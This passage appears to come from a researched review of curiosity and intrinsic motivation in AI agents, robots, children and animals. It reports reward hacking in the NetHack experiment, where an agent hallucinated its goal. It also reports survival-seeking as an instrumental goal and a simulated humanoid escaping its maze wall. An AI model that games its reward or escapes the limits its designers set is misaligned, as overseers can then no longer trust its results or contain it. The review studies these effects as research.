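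The novelty bonus also had limits. In *Private Eye* the agent scored 8,666, against 69,571 for an average human, and in *Pitfall!* it found no positive rewards. Even in *Montezuma's Revenge* it seldom finished the first level. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room is behind two doors, so a player has to save keys by leaving two easier doors shut. But opening those doors earns points immediately, and the agent finished the level only when it found the right order by chance. Most training runs took 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

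### Why curious agents avoid dying

Game programs usually send the learning algorithm a signal when a game ends, and the algorithm then counts all later rewards as zero. That alone can teach an agent to stay alive. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* therefore removed the signal, so that death simply returned the agent to the start of the game, but the agents still learned to avoid dying.

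The curious agents avoided dying because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen most often and could predict best. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. The pattern becomes less familiar as bricks disappear, but losing the last life restores the full wall, so a curious agent keeps the ball in play.

Some invented numbers show how much a death costs. Suppose an agent at the edge of known territory earns 1 unit of curiosity reward per step for as long as it stays alive. With a discount of 0.99, that is worth 100. If it dies, it spends 50 steps in familiar scenery before it gets back, so its prospects fall to

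$$0.99^{50} \times 100 \approx 60.5$$

Suppose it can try a jump with a 40% chance of reaching a secret room worth 200, and a 60% chance of death. The jump is worth $0.4 \times 200 + 0.6 \times 60.5 \approx 116$, so the agent jumps. If death ended all reward, the jump would be worth 80 and the agent would stay where it was. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* makes the same argument about a human player looking for a secret room, for whom the real penalty of a game over is replaying the dull part. Its agents found more rooms when a game over didn't end their curiosity reward.

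This counts as a survival goal only if an instrumental goal is enough. The agents behaved as if they preferred to live, although nobody had asked them to. But the preference depended on what followed death. If every restart produced a new map, the same reward would make dying attractive once the agent had explored the current one. Dying could also become attractive if points, like the curiosity reward, carried on counting after a game over. An agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, kill itself and repeat, so random network distillation counted points only up to each game over.

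The agents' behaviour also fits poorly with an attachment to survival itself. Once the novelty-seeking agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected all the points they could reliably get, they began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, stepping between laser gates and getting on and off disappearing bridges. The paper suggests that because these dangerous states are hard to reach, they stay rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a bonus.

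A trained policy might keep the habit of avoiding danger after the reason for it has gone, but the skills of a Mario agent trained by Pathak and colleagues evidently decayed when they no longer led to anything new. After training on the first level, the agent covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. It couldn't get past a certain hard point there, and it had already learned to predict everything before that point. After more training with curiosity as the only reward, its average distance fell to 97.5, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom. Distance isn't a direct measure of survival, so this is only indirect evidence about whether a habit of avoiding danger would last.

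A physical robot has more to lose than these agents, because a wrecked robot can't restart and will make no further discoveries. But it will take this into account only if its training reflects it. A robot that practised in a simulator where it could restart without penalty may have learned that falling downstairs leads only to a few seconds with little new to discover.

### A newer way to explore

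Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward an agent for being in situations that could lead to many different places. A network learns to match each state and action with what happened later in the same run, and the reward is high where it matches them badly. If the network were perfect, the average reward would be

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s_f \mid s, a)\,\big\|\,p(s_f)\big)$$

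where $s_f$ is a future state. Imagine that the cup robot has divided its time evenly among eight rooms. If it is in a hall from which it goes on to each room equally often, the two distributions are identical and the reward is 0, the highest possible. If it is in a cupboard that always leads back to the same room, the reward is −3 bits. The robot therefore prefers the hall.

Mohamed and colleagues tested this in simulation, with no task reward, on a four-legged robot and a humanoid in mazes and on an arm with a cube and two bins. Over five runs each, their agents covered more ground on average than agents with random network distillation or the 2017 curiosity module. Compared with a strong 2025 method, the new method did about equally well with the four-legged robot, better but less consistently with the humanoid, and worse with the arm. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game that resembles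 a two-dimensional *Minecraft*, it unlocked more achievements than three earlier exploration bonuses, again without any reward for them.

The humanoid also learned to leave its U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which it did not learn with any of the other methods. A designer relying on the wall to keep the robot in would have had no warning from tests of the weaker exploration methods.

### Agents that choose their own goals

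Unlike the agents described so far, which follow a reward from moment to moment, an autotelic agent first picks a goal. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), two such agents share a world and send each other messages to coordinate their choice of goals.

Choosing goals well is difficult because most goals in a large collection are either too easy or impossible. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes the ideal as a curriculum that the agent makes for itself, moving from easier goals to harder ones until it has mastered every achievable goal. Learning progress is a natural guide, but measuring it takes many trials. Trying each of 10,000 goals just ten times would take 100,000 attempts.

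*MAGELLAN* (2025) avoids this by having a language-model agent predict its own learning progress. The agent learns which goals are alike, so progress on one changes its estimates for similar goals, including ones it has never tried. In a test world called Little-Zoo, the agent mastered every goal. Earlier methods failed unless experts supplied a lot of knowledge about the goals.

Learning progress doesn't measure whether anyone would care about a skill. In *SENSEI* (2025), a model trained on images and text compares pairs of scenes and picks the more interesting one. A program turns the resulting ranking into a reward, and the agent's world model learns to predict that reward, so the agent can judge new situations without the image-and-text model. The agent gathers its own experience, but human-curated data have shaped what it treats as interesting.

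An agent can still cheat when a language model's preferences shape its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment by Klissarov and colleagues in the dungeon game *NetHack*. They used a language model's judgments of what looks like progress to train a reward model, and gave the agent the task of reaching a character called the Oracle. The agent found that it could take a drug and hallucinate. An image of the Oracle then appeared next to it, and the game's reward function recorded a success. This is close to the delusion box that Ring and Orseau imagined. Earlier algorithms had never found the trick, and the experimenters suspected that the new reward had helped their agent explore better and reach rarer parts of the game.

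Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave their agents no reward. They had a coding assistant running the language model Claude Opus 4.7 control a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent read its surroundings as text and kept notes in files. One file described it as curious and easily bored, but it had no assigned task, and a program prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. Thirteen copies ran for thirty hours each, and they built towers, bowled the rock at cubes and tested the island's physics. One copy drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 successive hours.

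Afterwards, Cloos and colleagues gave these agents one-hour tasks and compared them with thirteen newcomers that ran on the same model but had no notes:

| Result | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Most five-block towers built by one agent | 16 | 6 |
| Average number of objects placed on the highest peak | 10.3 | 3.5 |

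The model never changed, so any learning had to be in the notes. Throwing the rock hard enough makes extra cubes. When the experimenters deleted this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two. Six agents discovered that a cube flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump, which the simulator's builders hadn't known.

The notes also preserved mistakes. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the experimenters erased that belief. In the test for the tallest single tower, experienced agents did no better overall than newcomers, and two of them did worse than every newcomer.

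This is good evidence that a capable agent can fill its time with activities nobody specified and learn something useful from them. It doesn't show that curiosity can arise from nothing, because the model had learned from human text and these runs included a description of a curious character. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) argues more generally that an agent's implementation or prompt always limits the goals it chooses, even if the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

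### A household agent with seven values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, tried a more explicit source of goals. Their agent lives in a simulated home and has seven values, adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. They are bodily security, security of the surroundings, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after the home) and enrichment from everyday activities. A list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ sets how much each one matters, and the agent tries to maximise

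$$\Delta V = \sum_t \mathbf{w}^{\top} \Delta \mathbf{V}_t$$

where $\Delta \mathbf{V}_t$ lists what step $t$ contributes to each value. Suppose, with invented figures, that washing up adds 3 to stewardship and 1 to the security of the surroundings, while playing a game adds 4 to pleasure. An agent with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for stewardship, security and pleasure gets 2.0 from washing up and 0.8 from the game. If the weights for stewardship and pleasure change places, it gets 0.8 from washing up and 2.4 from the game.

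The agent turns its values into actions like this:

1. A language model proposes a list of sub-goals, written as facts that should become true, such as a cup being full.
2. A second prompt makes the model criticise the list and look for a better one under the same weights. This can happen four times.
3. A conventional planning program works out the actions for each sub-goal, or reports that no plan exists.
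4. After each sub-goal, the language model revises what remains.

Zhang and colleagues tested five sets of weights, each with two starting conditions. An achievement-minded agent slept first if it started exhausted. In the same condition, a pleasure-seeker spent its time on leisure and a steward spent its time on cleaning. The average value gain was 17.08, compared with 11.91 for the best of four other designs, though results varied widely between runs. The criticism step seems to account for most of that lead, because the gain without it was 12.42.

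A language model scored the runs, which is a weakness because a language model also made the plans. However, thirteen people compared pairs of runs, and their judgements correlated strongly with the model's scores. The scoring model also inferred each agent's weights from its behaviour. Although the agent was better at accumulating value, its weights were no easier to infer than those of the simplest rival, with a match of 0.80 against 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

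The system's goals are easier to inspect than a curious agent's because designers can read the weights and change them. But it explores very little. It works with a fixed set of rules about the home, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it can't discover that a bowl can also serve as a lid.

### Taking the wider tunnel

Intrinsic reward can also make an agent more cautious. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, built a square world with a thick wall across it and two tunnels through the wall. The narrow tunnel was a shorter way to the goal and the wide one a longer way. The agent's reward was

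$$R = \mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}} + \beta \times \text{empowerment}$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}}$ is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. Empowerment was lower in the narrow tunnel, where the agent kept bumping into the sides and so had fewer places it could get to in the next five steps. As Zhao and colleagues increased $\beta$, the agent came to prefer the wide tunnel, even though it took longer to arrive.

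They describe this route as safer, but nothing in the narrow tunnel could hurt the agent. If it hit a wall, the program moved it back into the open. The experiment shows that an empowerment bonus gives the agent more room to manoeuvre, which often helps it avoid accidents but doesn't guarantee that it will. The bonus also measures only the agent's own options, so a robot that barges past a child to reach the middle of a room may be increasing its empowerment.

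The weight on the bonus also has to be chosen carefully. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal, and the bonus stopped with it. The discount was 0.95, so an agent that could collect a steady bonus of more than 0.05 per step would do better never to reach the goal. The bonus would be worth more than $0.05/(1 - 0.95) = 1$ in total, while reaching the goal is worth only 1.

### Named goals and goals that appeared as a means

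In most of these experiments, the behaviour that people remember isn't what the reward named.

| Agent | What the reward or objective named | What appeared as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Curious Mario | Results of its actions that it failed to predict | Dodging and killing enemies |
| Curious *Breakout* player | The same | Keeping the ball in play |
| Novelty-seeker in *Montezuma's Revenge* | Unfamiliar screens | Fetching keys and opening doors |
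| Humanoid in the maze | Situations with unpredictable futures | Jumping over the wall |
| Household agent | Seven weighted values | Turning on a light before reading |
| Agent with two tunnels | Arriving, and having options | Taking the longer route |

The right-hand column is harder for a designer to predict because it depends on the world as well as the reward. Mario fights because enemies stand between him and the next screen. The same curiosity would produce no fighting in a world without enemies, and in a house with a locked study it might lead an agent to look for keys. The list of means also grows with the agent's ability, as the jump over the wall shows.

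Simulation makes some of this look easier than it would be elsewhere, because simulated worlds can be reset. After every game over, the agent starts again undamaged. The island world was reset every hour, so when one agent threw the ring into the sea, it got the ring back at the next reset. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm had no resets in its first unattended attempts, so each attempt began where the last had ended.

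Simulated agents can also fail without lasting damage. They die many times in a year's worth of *Montezuma's Revenge* frames, but a robot that kept approaching the top of a staircase, as those agents kept approaching the game's deadly skulls, could be wrecked by a single fall. A learner that needs thousands of failures to discover a danger can't discover it that way with only one body.

The worlds are also small. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has 24 rooms, so finding 21 of them covers nearly all of it. The island agents received the exact position of every object as text, and the household agent received a complete list of true facts about its home, whereas a robot has to work these things out from a camera. The simulated home also has no other people in it, so the household agent has no opportunity to disturb anyone. For the same reason, its designers left out Schwartz's value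 of power, and merged care for others and obedience to rules into looking after the home.

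## Experiments with physical robots that explore on their own

Researchers were experimenting with curious robots a decade before Pathak and colleagues tried curiosity on *Super Mario Bros.* A physical robot gets much less practice than a simulated one, so researchers have generally made its world very small or taught it some skills first.

### A robot dog on a play mat

In the Playground Experiment of 2007, Oudeyer and colleagues put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with several toys. The dog couldn't walk, but it could bite one toy and hit another with a leg to make it swing. For each action it chose up to five numbers, which set the direction of its head, the strength and angle of a blow, and the depth of a crouching bite. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. The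 dog had to discover how its actions affected its sensors, for example that they would detect a swinging toy only if its head was turned toward the toy.

The program rewarded the dog for learning progress, measured as a drop in its prediction errors. It divided the dog's experience into regions of similar situations and compared errors only within a region. Otherwise, the dog could have earned a reward without learning anything, because switching from hitting toys, which it predicted badly, to turning its head, which it predicted well, would have lowered its average error. The dog favoured actions from the region where its predictions were improving fastest.

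One run went like this:

1. The dog acted at random and hardly ever bit or hit anything.
2. It stopped biting and hitting, and only turned its head.
3. It bit in every direction, whether or not there was a toy there.
4. It hit out in the same undirected way.
5. It went back to looking, but now around one toy, as the toy went in and out of view.
6. It turned to the toy it could bite, and often bit it.
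7. It concentrated on the toy it could set swinging, and often succeeded.

The robot dog moved from simpler activities to more complicated ones, although nobody had given it a sequence. Turning the head takes two numbers to control, biting takes three and hitting takes four.

A single run took nearly a day, so to get statistics Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of the dog's actions, trained a model of the play mat on them and ran 200 experiments inside the model. The simulated dog reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run, and one of repeated successful hitting in 78% of runs. Only 34% of runs went through the whole progression from looking, through misdirected bites and blows, to well-aimed ones, so the order is only a tendency.

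Nobody had rewarded the robot dog for biting, so this is good evidence that a physical robot can pick up a skill just because the skill is learnable. However, the set-up made learning easy. Oudeyer and colleagues deliberately had the dog wait until the toys had come to rest, so every action began from the same situation and a failure never made the next attempt harder. They also warned that a physical robot rewarded for surprise might keep running fast into a wall, because it can't predict exactly how it will bounce.

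### Choosing a result before choosing a movement

An arm with several joints can make an enormous number of movements, and most of them touch nothing. In goal babbling, the robot therefore first picks a result to aim for, such as a ball rolling to the left. It then tries a slightly changed version of the remembered movement that came closest to that result, and records what happens.

*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) describes an experiment with a Poppy Torso, a 3D-printed humanoid that sat in front of two joysticks and used one arm. The right joystick steered a toy robot, which could push a tennis ball around an arena. The ball turned on lights when it moved fast and made a sound when it touched the edge. The left joystick controlled nothing. The humanoid's list of 15 objects included eight that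 it couldn't affect, two of which moved at random.

In the longer version that Forestier, Portelas and colleagues published in 2022, six copies of the set-up worked in parallel and each run lasted 20,000 movements. The robot first chose an object, usually one it was getting better at moving, and then a random goal for that object. Forestier and colleagues compared this with four other ways of choosing what to do. The figures below show what percentage of a grid of possible positions (or pitches, for the sound) the median run covered.

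| Object | Object chosen by progress | Order set by engineers | Object chosen at random | Ball only | Random movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left joystick | 22 | 26 | 18 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Right joystick | 18 | 17 | 11 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Toy robot | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ball | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A robot whose only goal was to move the ball barely moved it. The robots that did move it learned to do so through other objects, which nobody had told them were tools. Random movements knocked the left joystick about 2.9% of the time. Practising with the left joystick made the arm hit the right joystick 3.3% of the time, and practising with the right joystick moved the toy robot 23% of the time.

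Choosing objects by learning progress worked about as well overall as following the order the engineers had devised, and better for the right joystick and the sound. But choosing objects at random worked nearly as well for the toy robot and the ball, so a good part of the success came from practising on separate objects, which the engineers had separated for the robot. When the robot had to set a goal for all 15 objects at once, it explored little beyond the movements of its own hand.

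### Discovering the goals as well

In *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots*, Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025) started their robot with an empty list of goals. The robot was a UR5e arm at a table with buttons, boxes and a red cylinder. Their program, H-GRAIL, stored a new goal whenever the arm caused an interesting change in the camera image, such as a button lighting up when pressed. The cylinder vanished from view when the gripper closed around it, so the program stored its disappearance as a goal, which in practice meant grasping it.

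H-GRAIL chooses between looking for new goals and getting better at known ones. When it looks for new goals, it picks a starting situation that has led to discoveries before and recreates it using skills it already has. For example, a robot that can hold a cylinder is much closer to discovering that the cylinder fits in a box. H-GRAIL also learns which goals it has to reach before others.

There were six goals to discover. Romero and colleagues ran the experiment ten times, and halfway through each run they removed one button and added a round box. H-GRAIL found the goals sooner than two simpler versions did. One of these found goals only by accident while practising, and the other searched without choosing where to start. The advantage was largest for putting the cylinder in a box. H-GRAIL also coped better when the objects changed. In *H-GRAIL*, Baldassarre and Santucci (2025) present the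 combination of discovery, practice and handling changing conditions as new, since earlier systems mostly handled them separately.

This is as close as any of these robots comes to choosing its own goals, but all six goals were confined to one table. The robot also received its distance from every object, so it didn't have to work out where things were. Romero and colleagues don't report how many hours the robot ran or how often people intervened, which makes it hard to judge how well the method would work unattended.

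### Robots that proposed their own tasks

Google DeepMind tried a much wider range of places and objects in *AutoRT* (2024). Over seven months, 53 robots attempted about 77,000 tasks in offices, kitchens and cafeterias in four buildings. The robots earned no intrinsic reward. The variety came from language models, in these steps:

1. The robot drove to a random spot near some objects.
2. A model that handles images and text described the scene.
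3. A language model proposed tasks, following a list of written rules that the project called a robot constitution.
4. A second prompt checked each task against the rules and the robot's abilities, and assigned it to a scripted pick-up routine, a learned policy called RT-2 or a person with a remote control.
5. The robot attempted one of the accepted tasks, and a program scored how much the recording differed from earlier ones.

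The rules began with a version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. They also required the model to avoid people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, and electrical equipment, and not to propose tasks that required two arms or lifting anything too heavy. An optional last rule let people add a general instruction. With instructions to propose tasks of a certain kind, such as gardening or cleaning, the share of relevant proposals rose from 28% to 61%.

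The rules helped, but supervision was still necessary. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, people judged 31 unsuitable, and the check caught only 17 of those. The other 14 all went to people operating the robots by remote control, who refused them. The project also tested proposals in scenes set up with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. There, 18% of the proposals were acceptable with no rules and no check, compared with 83% when the rules were included in both steps.

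About 95% of the attempts used the scripted routine, which succeeded 21% of the time. RT-2 succeeded in 4.7% of its attempts and people in 82% of theirs. After training on the new data, an older robot model picked things up from unfamiliar heights in 3 of 24 attempts, up from 0, and wiped successfully in 3 of 10, up from 1. When the new data included only the remote-control attempts, the model still couldn't pick anything up from those heights, so the robots' own attempts seem to have helped, though three successes are very little evidence. *AutoRT* shows more convincingly that robots can collect varied experience on a large scale than that they can learn much from it.

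### Practising with less human help

The robots of 2026 learn more from their own attempts, mainly because they start with more skill and repeat fewer tasks. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave one arm eight tasks in four opposite pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so that finishing one task often set up another. Before each attempt, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Terra checked the table to identify which tasks were possible. The program then favoured those the arm had recently done badly. A task with a 40% success rate got a weight of 0.6 and one with a 90% success rate got 0.1, so if both were possible, the arm practised the first six times as often. The model then compared pictures from before and after the attempt to judge whether it had succeeded.

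This rule weights tasks by failure rather than progress, so a task the arm could never do would keep the highest weight forever, just as a noisy TV keeps a surprise-seeking agent watching. Fang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the arm, which learned the tasks from 400 human demonstrations, can already do every task some of the time.

Other systems produce data for later training. *Tether* (2026) fits recorded movements to the current positions of the objects and has the robot keep playing from wherever the last attempt ended. In *PlayWorld* (2026), a model proposes tasks from the camera image, as in *AutoRT*, and the recordings are used to train a world model. In *PlayPolicy* (2026), people first play with objects by remote control, without any goal. A robot learns to imitate their play and then continues by itself. It is supposed to pick up safe habits from the people it imitates,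 instead of being programmed to be safe.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments, in which up to 96 robots share one policy. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of the robot's observations from shortly before the end of the attempt. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the most similar passages, usually ten, and trains the shared policy on them more often. One robot's failure therefore affects the training of the whole fleet, but the policy imitates only actions that worked.

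| System | Robots or time | Human help during practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | One arm, 456 attempts in 6 hours | 30 interventions | Average success rose from 55% to 71.9% over five runs |
| *Tether* | About 26 hours, 1,946 attempts at 6 tasks | 5 interventions | 1,085 successful attempts, which improved policies trained on them |
| *PlayWorld* | Up to 8 hours without a break | None during a session | Data for a world model |
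| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Up to 96 robots, 5 tasks | People judged every attempt and reset the scene | Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3% |

In the fleet experiment, failures at packaging phones fell from about one in five to one in sixty, in a test on two robots that had gathered none of the training data. Final success rates on the five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%.

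### How far robots go beyond curated data

Robots now improve by learning from movements that no person performed or individually chose. Both the single arm and the fleet started from policies that people had taught, and both became clearly more reliable through practice. Their starting scores show what human teaching had achieved, which for the fleet included corrections as well as demonstrations. Robots can therefore keep improving without more demonstrations, although more demonstrations might have helped just as much.

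None of these experiments combines a free choice of goals with skills that would be useful in a house. The fleet practised five tasks that people had chosen, and the single arm chose from a list of eight. The Poppy robot and H-GRAIL had more control over what they learned, but they learned to push joysticks and put a cylinder in a box. *AutoRT* had by far the widest choice, with more than 6,650 different instructions, but it produced little improvement.

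Few physical robots have been trained on curiosity alone. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms using only intrinsic rewards, to test whether the images the arms collected would improve a vision model. Adding a reward for unpredictable results to one for unfamiliar images reduced the model's error by 14.5%. But they ran all their experiments in simulation, for 10 million steps, which would take a single physical arm nearly twelve days at ten steps a second.

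Physical robots do seek experience beyond what people select for them if engineers build them to, but so far they have mostly explored areas no wider than a table.

### What stops them

Misplaced objects cause the most interruptions. Of the 30 times people had to help Fang and colleagues' arm, 21 followed an object landing awkwardly, 7 involved objects the arm couldn't separate, and 2 involved objects out of reach. People had to help every 12 minutes on average, although the longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. *Tether* needed help only once in about five hours, though on different tasks.

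Several of these experiments depend on not having to reset the scene by hand. The robot dog's toys came to rest by themselves. Poppy's joysticks sprang back, and its arena sloped so that the ball rolled towards the middle. Fang and colleagues used pairs of tasks that undo each other, but they acknowledge that this may not extend to tasks that leave the robot nothing useful to do next.

Learning is also slow. The first Poppy experiments took about ten hours for 5,000 movements. At that rate, the 71 runs in the 2022 comparison would have taken six robots nearly three weeks of running day and night. A fleet can learn faster by gathering experience in parallel, and larger fleets generally learned more when the time per robot was held constant. This works better for a factory with 96 robots packaging phones than for one robot learning about a particular kitchen.

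During the 96-robot run, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours for each robot, but downtime was only 1.3% of total robot time. The other robots kept working while the program restarted the one that had failed. However, these robots were repeating tasks they already did fairly well, and curiosity might put more strain on a robot's body. Zarifis and colleagues found that rewarding prediction error favoured large movements, because their results are harder to predict, and they had to adjust the reward to offset this.

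The need for human judgement looks like the easiest obstacle to remove. GPT-5.6 Terra's judgements of success or failure matched people's in all 100 pairs of pictures that Fang and colleagues tested, and it correctly identified which tasks were possible in 96 of 100 scenes. People still judged every attempt in the fleet experiment, but a model could probably do much of that work.

The narrow range of tasks will be harder to change, because it is partly deliberate. Fang and colleagues used a fixed list so that the arm would attempt only tasks its starting policy could support, though they would like later versions to discover new things to practise. *PlayWorld* can leave a robot unattended for eight hours partly because a safety filter keeps it within conservative limits on where it can move. *AutoRT* let its robots drive around offices and kitchens, but each supervisor watched only three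 to five of them, and people sometimes had to reject tasks the language model proposed.

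## Evidence from animals and children

Children and animals are the only well-developed examples of learners that have physical bodies and choose much of their own experience, so they show that such learners are possible. A toddler, for example, will explore a whole house, which is more than any robot has done out of curiosity alone. Children and animals are a weaker guide to the goals a machine would pursue, because evolution shaped their drives and engineers would choose the machine's.

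### Exploring when nothing depends on it

An agent that wants knowledge for its own sake should look for information even when it can't use it. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote et al., 2026), a review of theories and experiments, describes monkeys that gave up rewards for information that brought them no reward. In another experiment, monkeys' dopamine neurons fired for an informative cue just as they did for a drop of juice, although the information couldn't change the outcome. Rats preferred exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food.

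So animals seek experience beyond what their immediate needs require. It is harder to say which of the intrinsic rewards, if any, describes what they seek.

### Children, adults and programs in one game

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, studied this question using Crafter, a game in which players gather wood and stone, make tools, and must eat, drink and sleep to stay alive. They analysed the play of 26 children, aged 8 to 12, and 24 adults. A short video explained the controller, but nobody mentioned a goal and the screen showed no score. Each person could play for up to 20 minutes.

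Three learning programs played for a million steps each. One had a reward for entropy (the variety of situations it visited), one had a reward for novelty meant to encourage information gain, and one had an extrinsic reward for unlocking the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe. Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities for every player:

| Measure | What raised it | Relation to people's achievements |
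|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Spreading time over many different situations | Positive in children and adults |
| Information gain | Trying actions that the player had seldom tried in that situation | No consistent relation |
| Empowerment | Finding actions with distinct, reliable results | Positive in children and adults |

Entropy (variety) rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment (control) kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be the better guide for beginners, and that control may be better for those who have already seen most of what there is to see.

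The result for information gain depends on their measure, $\log(1+N)$, where $N$ is the number of times a player had tried an action in a situation. In bits, the first try adds 1, the second 0.58 and the tenth 0.14, whether or not anything happens, so a player who presses every button in front of every tree scores well. Under the definition based on changing beliefs, a player who already knew that a button did nothing would gain no information by pressing it.

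The positive results also follow partly from how the measures were defined. The description of a situation included what the player was carrying, so making a pickaxe both unlocked an achievement and created a new situation. Empowerment was a sum over all situations, and untried actions added little to it, so players who had discovered more had higher totals. People who explored well ended up with variety and control, but the correlations don't show that they were seeking either.

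Both programs with intrinsic rewards scored below the adults on every measure of exploration, and the programs needed more than a hundred times as much play to reach similar performance. The program trained to increase entropy had less entropy than the other two programs. The program with the extrinsic reward matched the adults on average achievements per game, but its reward was close to a direct measure of that score. People also had an advantage, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played *Minecraft*, which Crafter resembles.

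Some players also talked to themselves, which the three measures don't capture. Among the ten children who made at least five such remarks, those who more often named a goal, such as "I need meat!", also unlocked more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.8). Asking questions showed no such correlation. Ten children are too few to settle whether naming a goal helps or whether good players just have more goals to name. One player decided to "figure out what happens when i die", which was a sensible experiment because the game restarts.

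### A fish that gives up and a fly that turns

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can record activity across the whole brain while a larva behaves. In one experiment, researchers held a larva's head still and showed it a moving pattern that made it seem to be drifting backwards. Swimming had no effect on the pattern. The larva struggled, gave up for a while and then tried again. Certain neurons signalled each failure, and astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, added up these signals and eventually suppressed swimming.

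Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, reproduced this behaviour in a simulated fish, which is embodied only in the broad sense. Their intrinsic reward, 3M-Progress, works like this:

1. The agent learns a world model in simulated water where swimming moves it. The program then freezes this model as a memory of how swimming normally works.
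2. The program holds the agent's head still in a copy of the laboratory set-up, and the agent begins to learn a second model.
3. At each step, the program measures the mismatch $\epsilon_t$ between the predictions of the two models.
4. It compares the mismatch with a running average $\hat{\epsilon}_t$ and gives the reward $r_t = |\hat{\epsilon}_t - \epsilon_t|$.

Suppose the mismatch is 2 when the agent swims, because the old model predicts movement and the new one doesn't, and 0 when it rests. After a long struggle the average is close to 2, so resting earns about 2. The average then drifts towards 0, and soon swimming earns more than resting. Because the old model never changes, this cycle continues, whereas a reward for learning progress would fade.

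The 3M-Progress agent came to alternate between effort and rest, as the fish larvae do. Agents given one of four other intrinsic rewards, including surprise and learning progress, ended up always swimming or always resting. Keller and colleagues also paired each recorded brain cell with the artificial unit whose activity most resembled its own. Around the moments when the fish gave up, the 3M-Progress agent accounted for nearly all the brain activity that any model could be expected to explain, a limit estimated from how closely one larva's activity matched another's.

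*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, the final version of the paper, calls this the first embodied agent to predict brain data entirely by pursuing an intrinsic goal. The match is impressive because the agent had no fish data to learn from. But the intrinsic goal was not the only training signal. To build the frozen memory, Keller and colleagues first trained the agent with a reward for holding its position and then resting, and they later added a penalty for effort. They had also designed the intrinsic reward with this experiment in mind. The result shows that a drive of this kind *could* produce the behaviour, but it covers only one situation and one pattern of giving up.

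A follow-up on fruit flies favoured a different drive, skill discovery, the relative of empowerment that rewards distinguishable skills. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, a separate paper with the same main title, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fly with each of 20 intrinsic rewards and compared the results with recordings of nine real flies walking on a ball in the dark. In the real flies, activity in one brain region 8 to 15 seconds before a turn predicted its direction with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Skill discovery matched the real flies best. Its skills also differed in how strongly they favoured left or right turns, much as individual flies do. Nine of the 20 rewards produced agents that never turned or turned only one way.

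Even the skill-discovery agent, the best match, resembled a fly only loosely. Its internal activity predicted its turns with 82.1% accuracy, which made it more predictable than a fly. Animals may well have several drives at once, and different experiments may reveal different ones. Kutscher and colleagues cite studies in which mice kept seeking varied sights and sounds after they knew what caused them, and wanted them even more than before. The mice seem to have wanted variety rather than a chance to learn.

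### Variety as the purpose of behaviour

Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that an animal has one permanent objective, which all these drives serve. The drives, such as thirst, are temporary, and they lead to short-lived goals such as walking to a particular well. In this scheme, an animal drinks so that it can go on moving and exploring, whereas most theories treat reward as the main objective and curiosity as a way to get more of it. Moreno-Bote and colleagues add that a single permanent objective avoids an endless regress in which every goal needs a higher goal to explain it.

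The version they take as their main example, the maximum occupancy principle, has an animal maximise the variety of its future actions and states:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t \big[H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$H(A \mid s_t)$ measures the variety of actions the animal might take, $H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)$ measures the variety of results an action might have, and $\beta$ is the weight on the second term.

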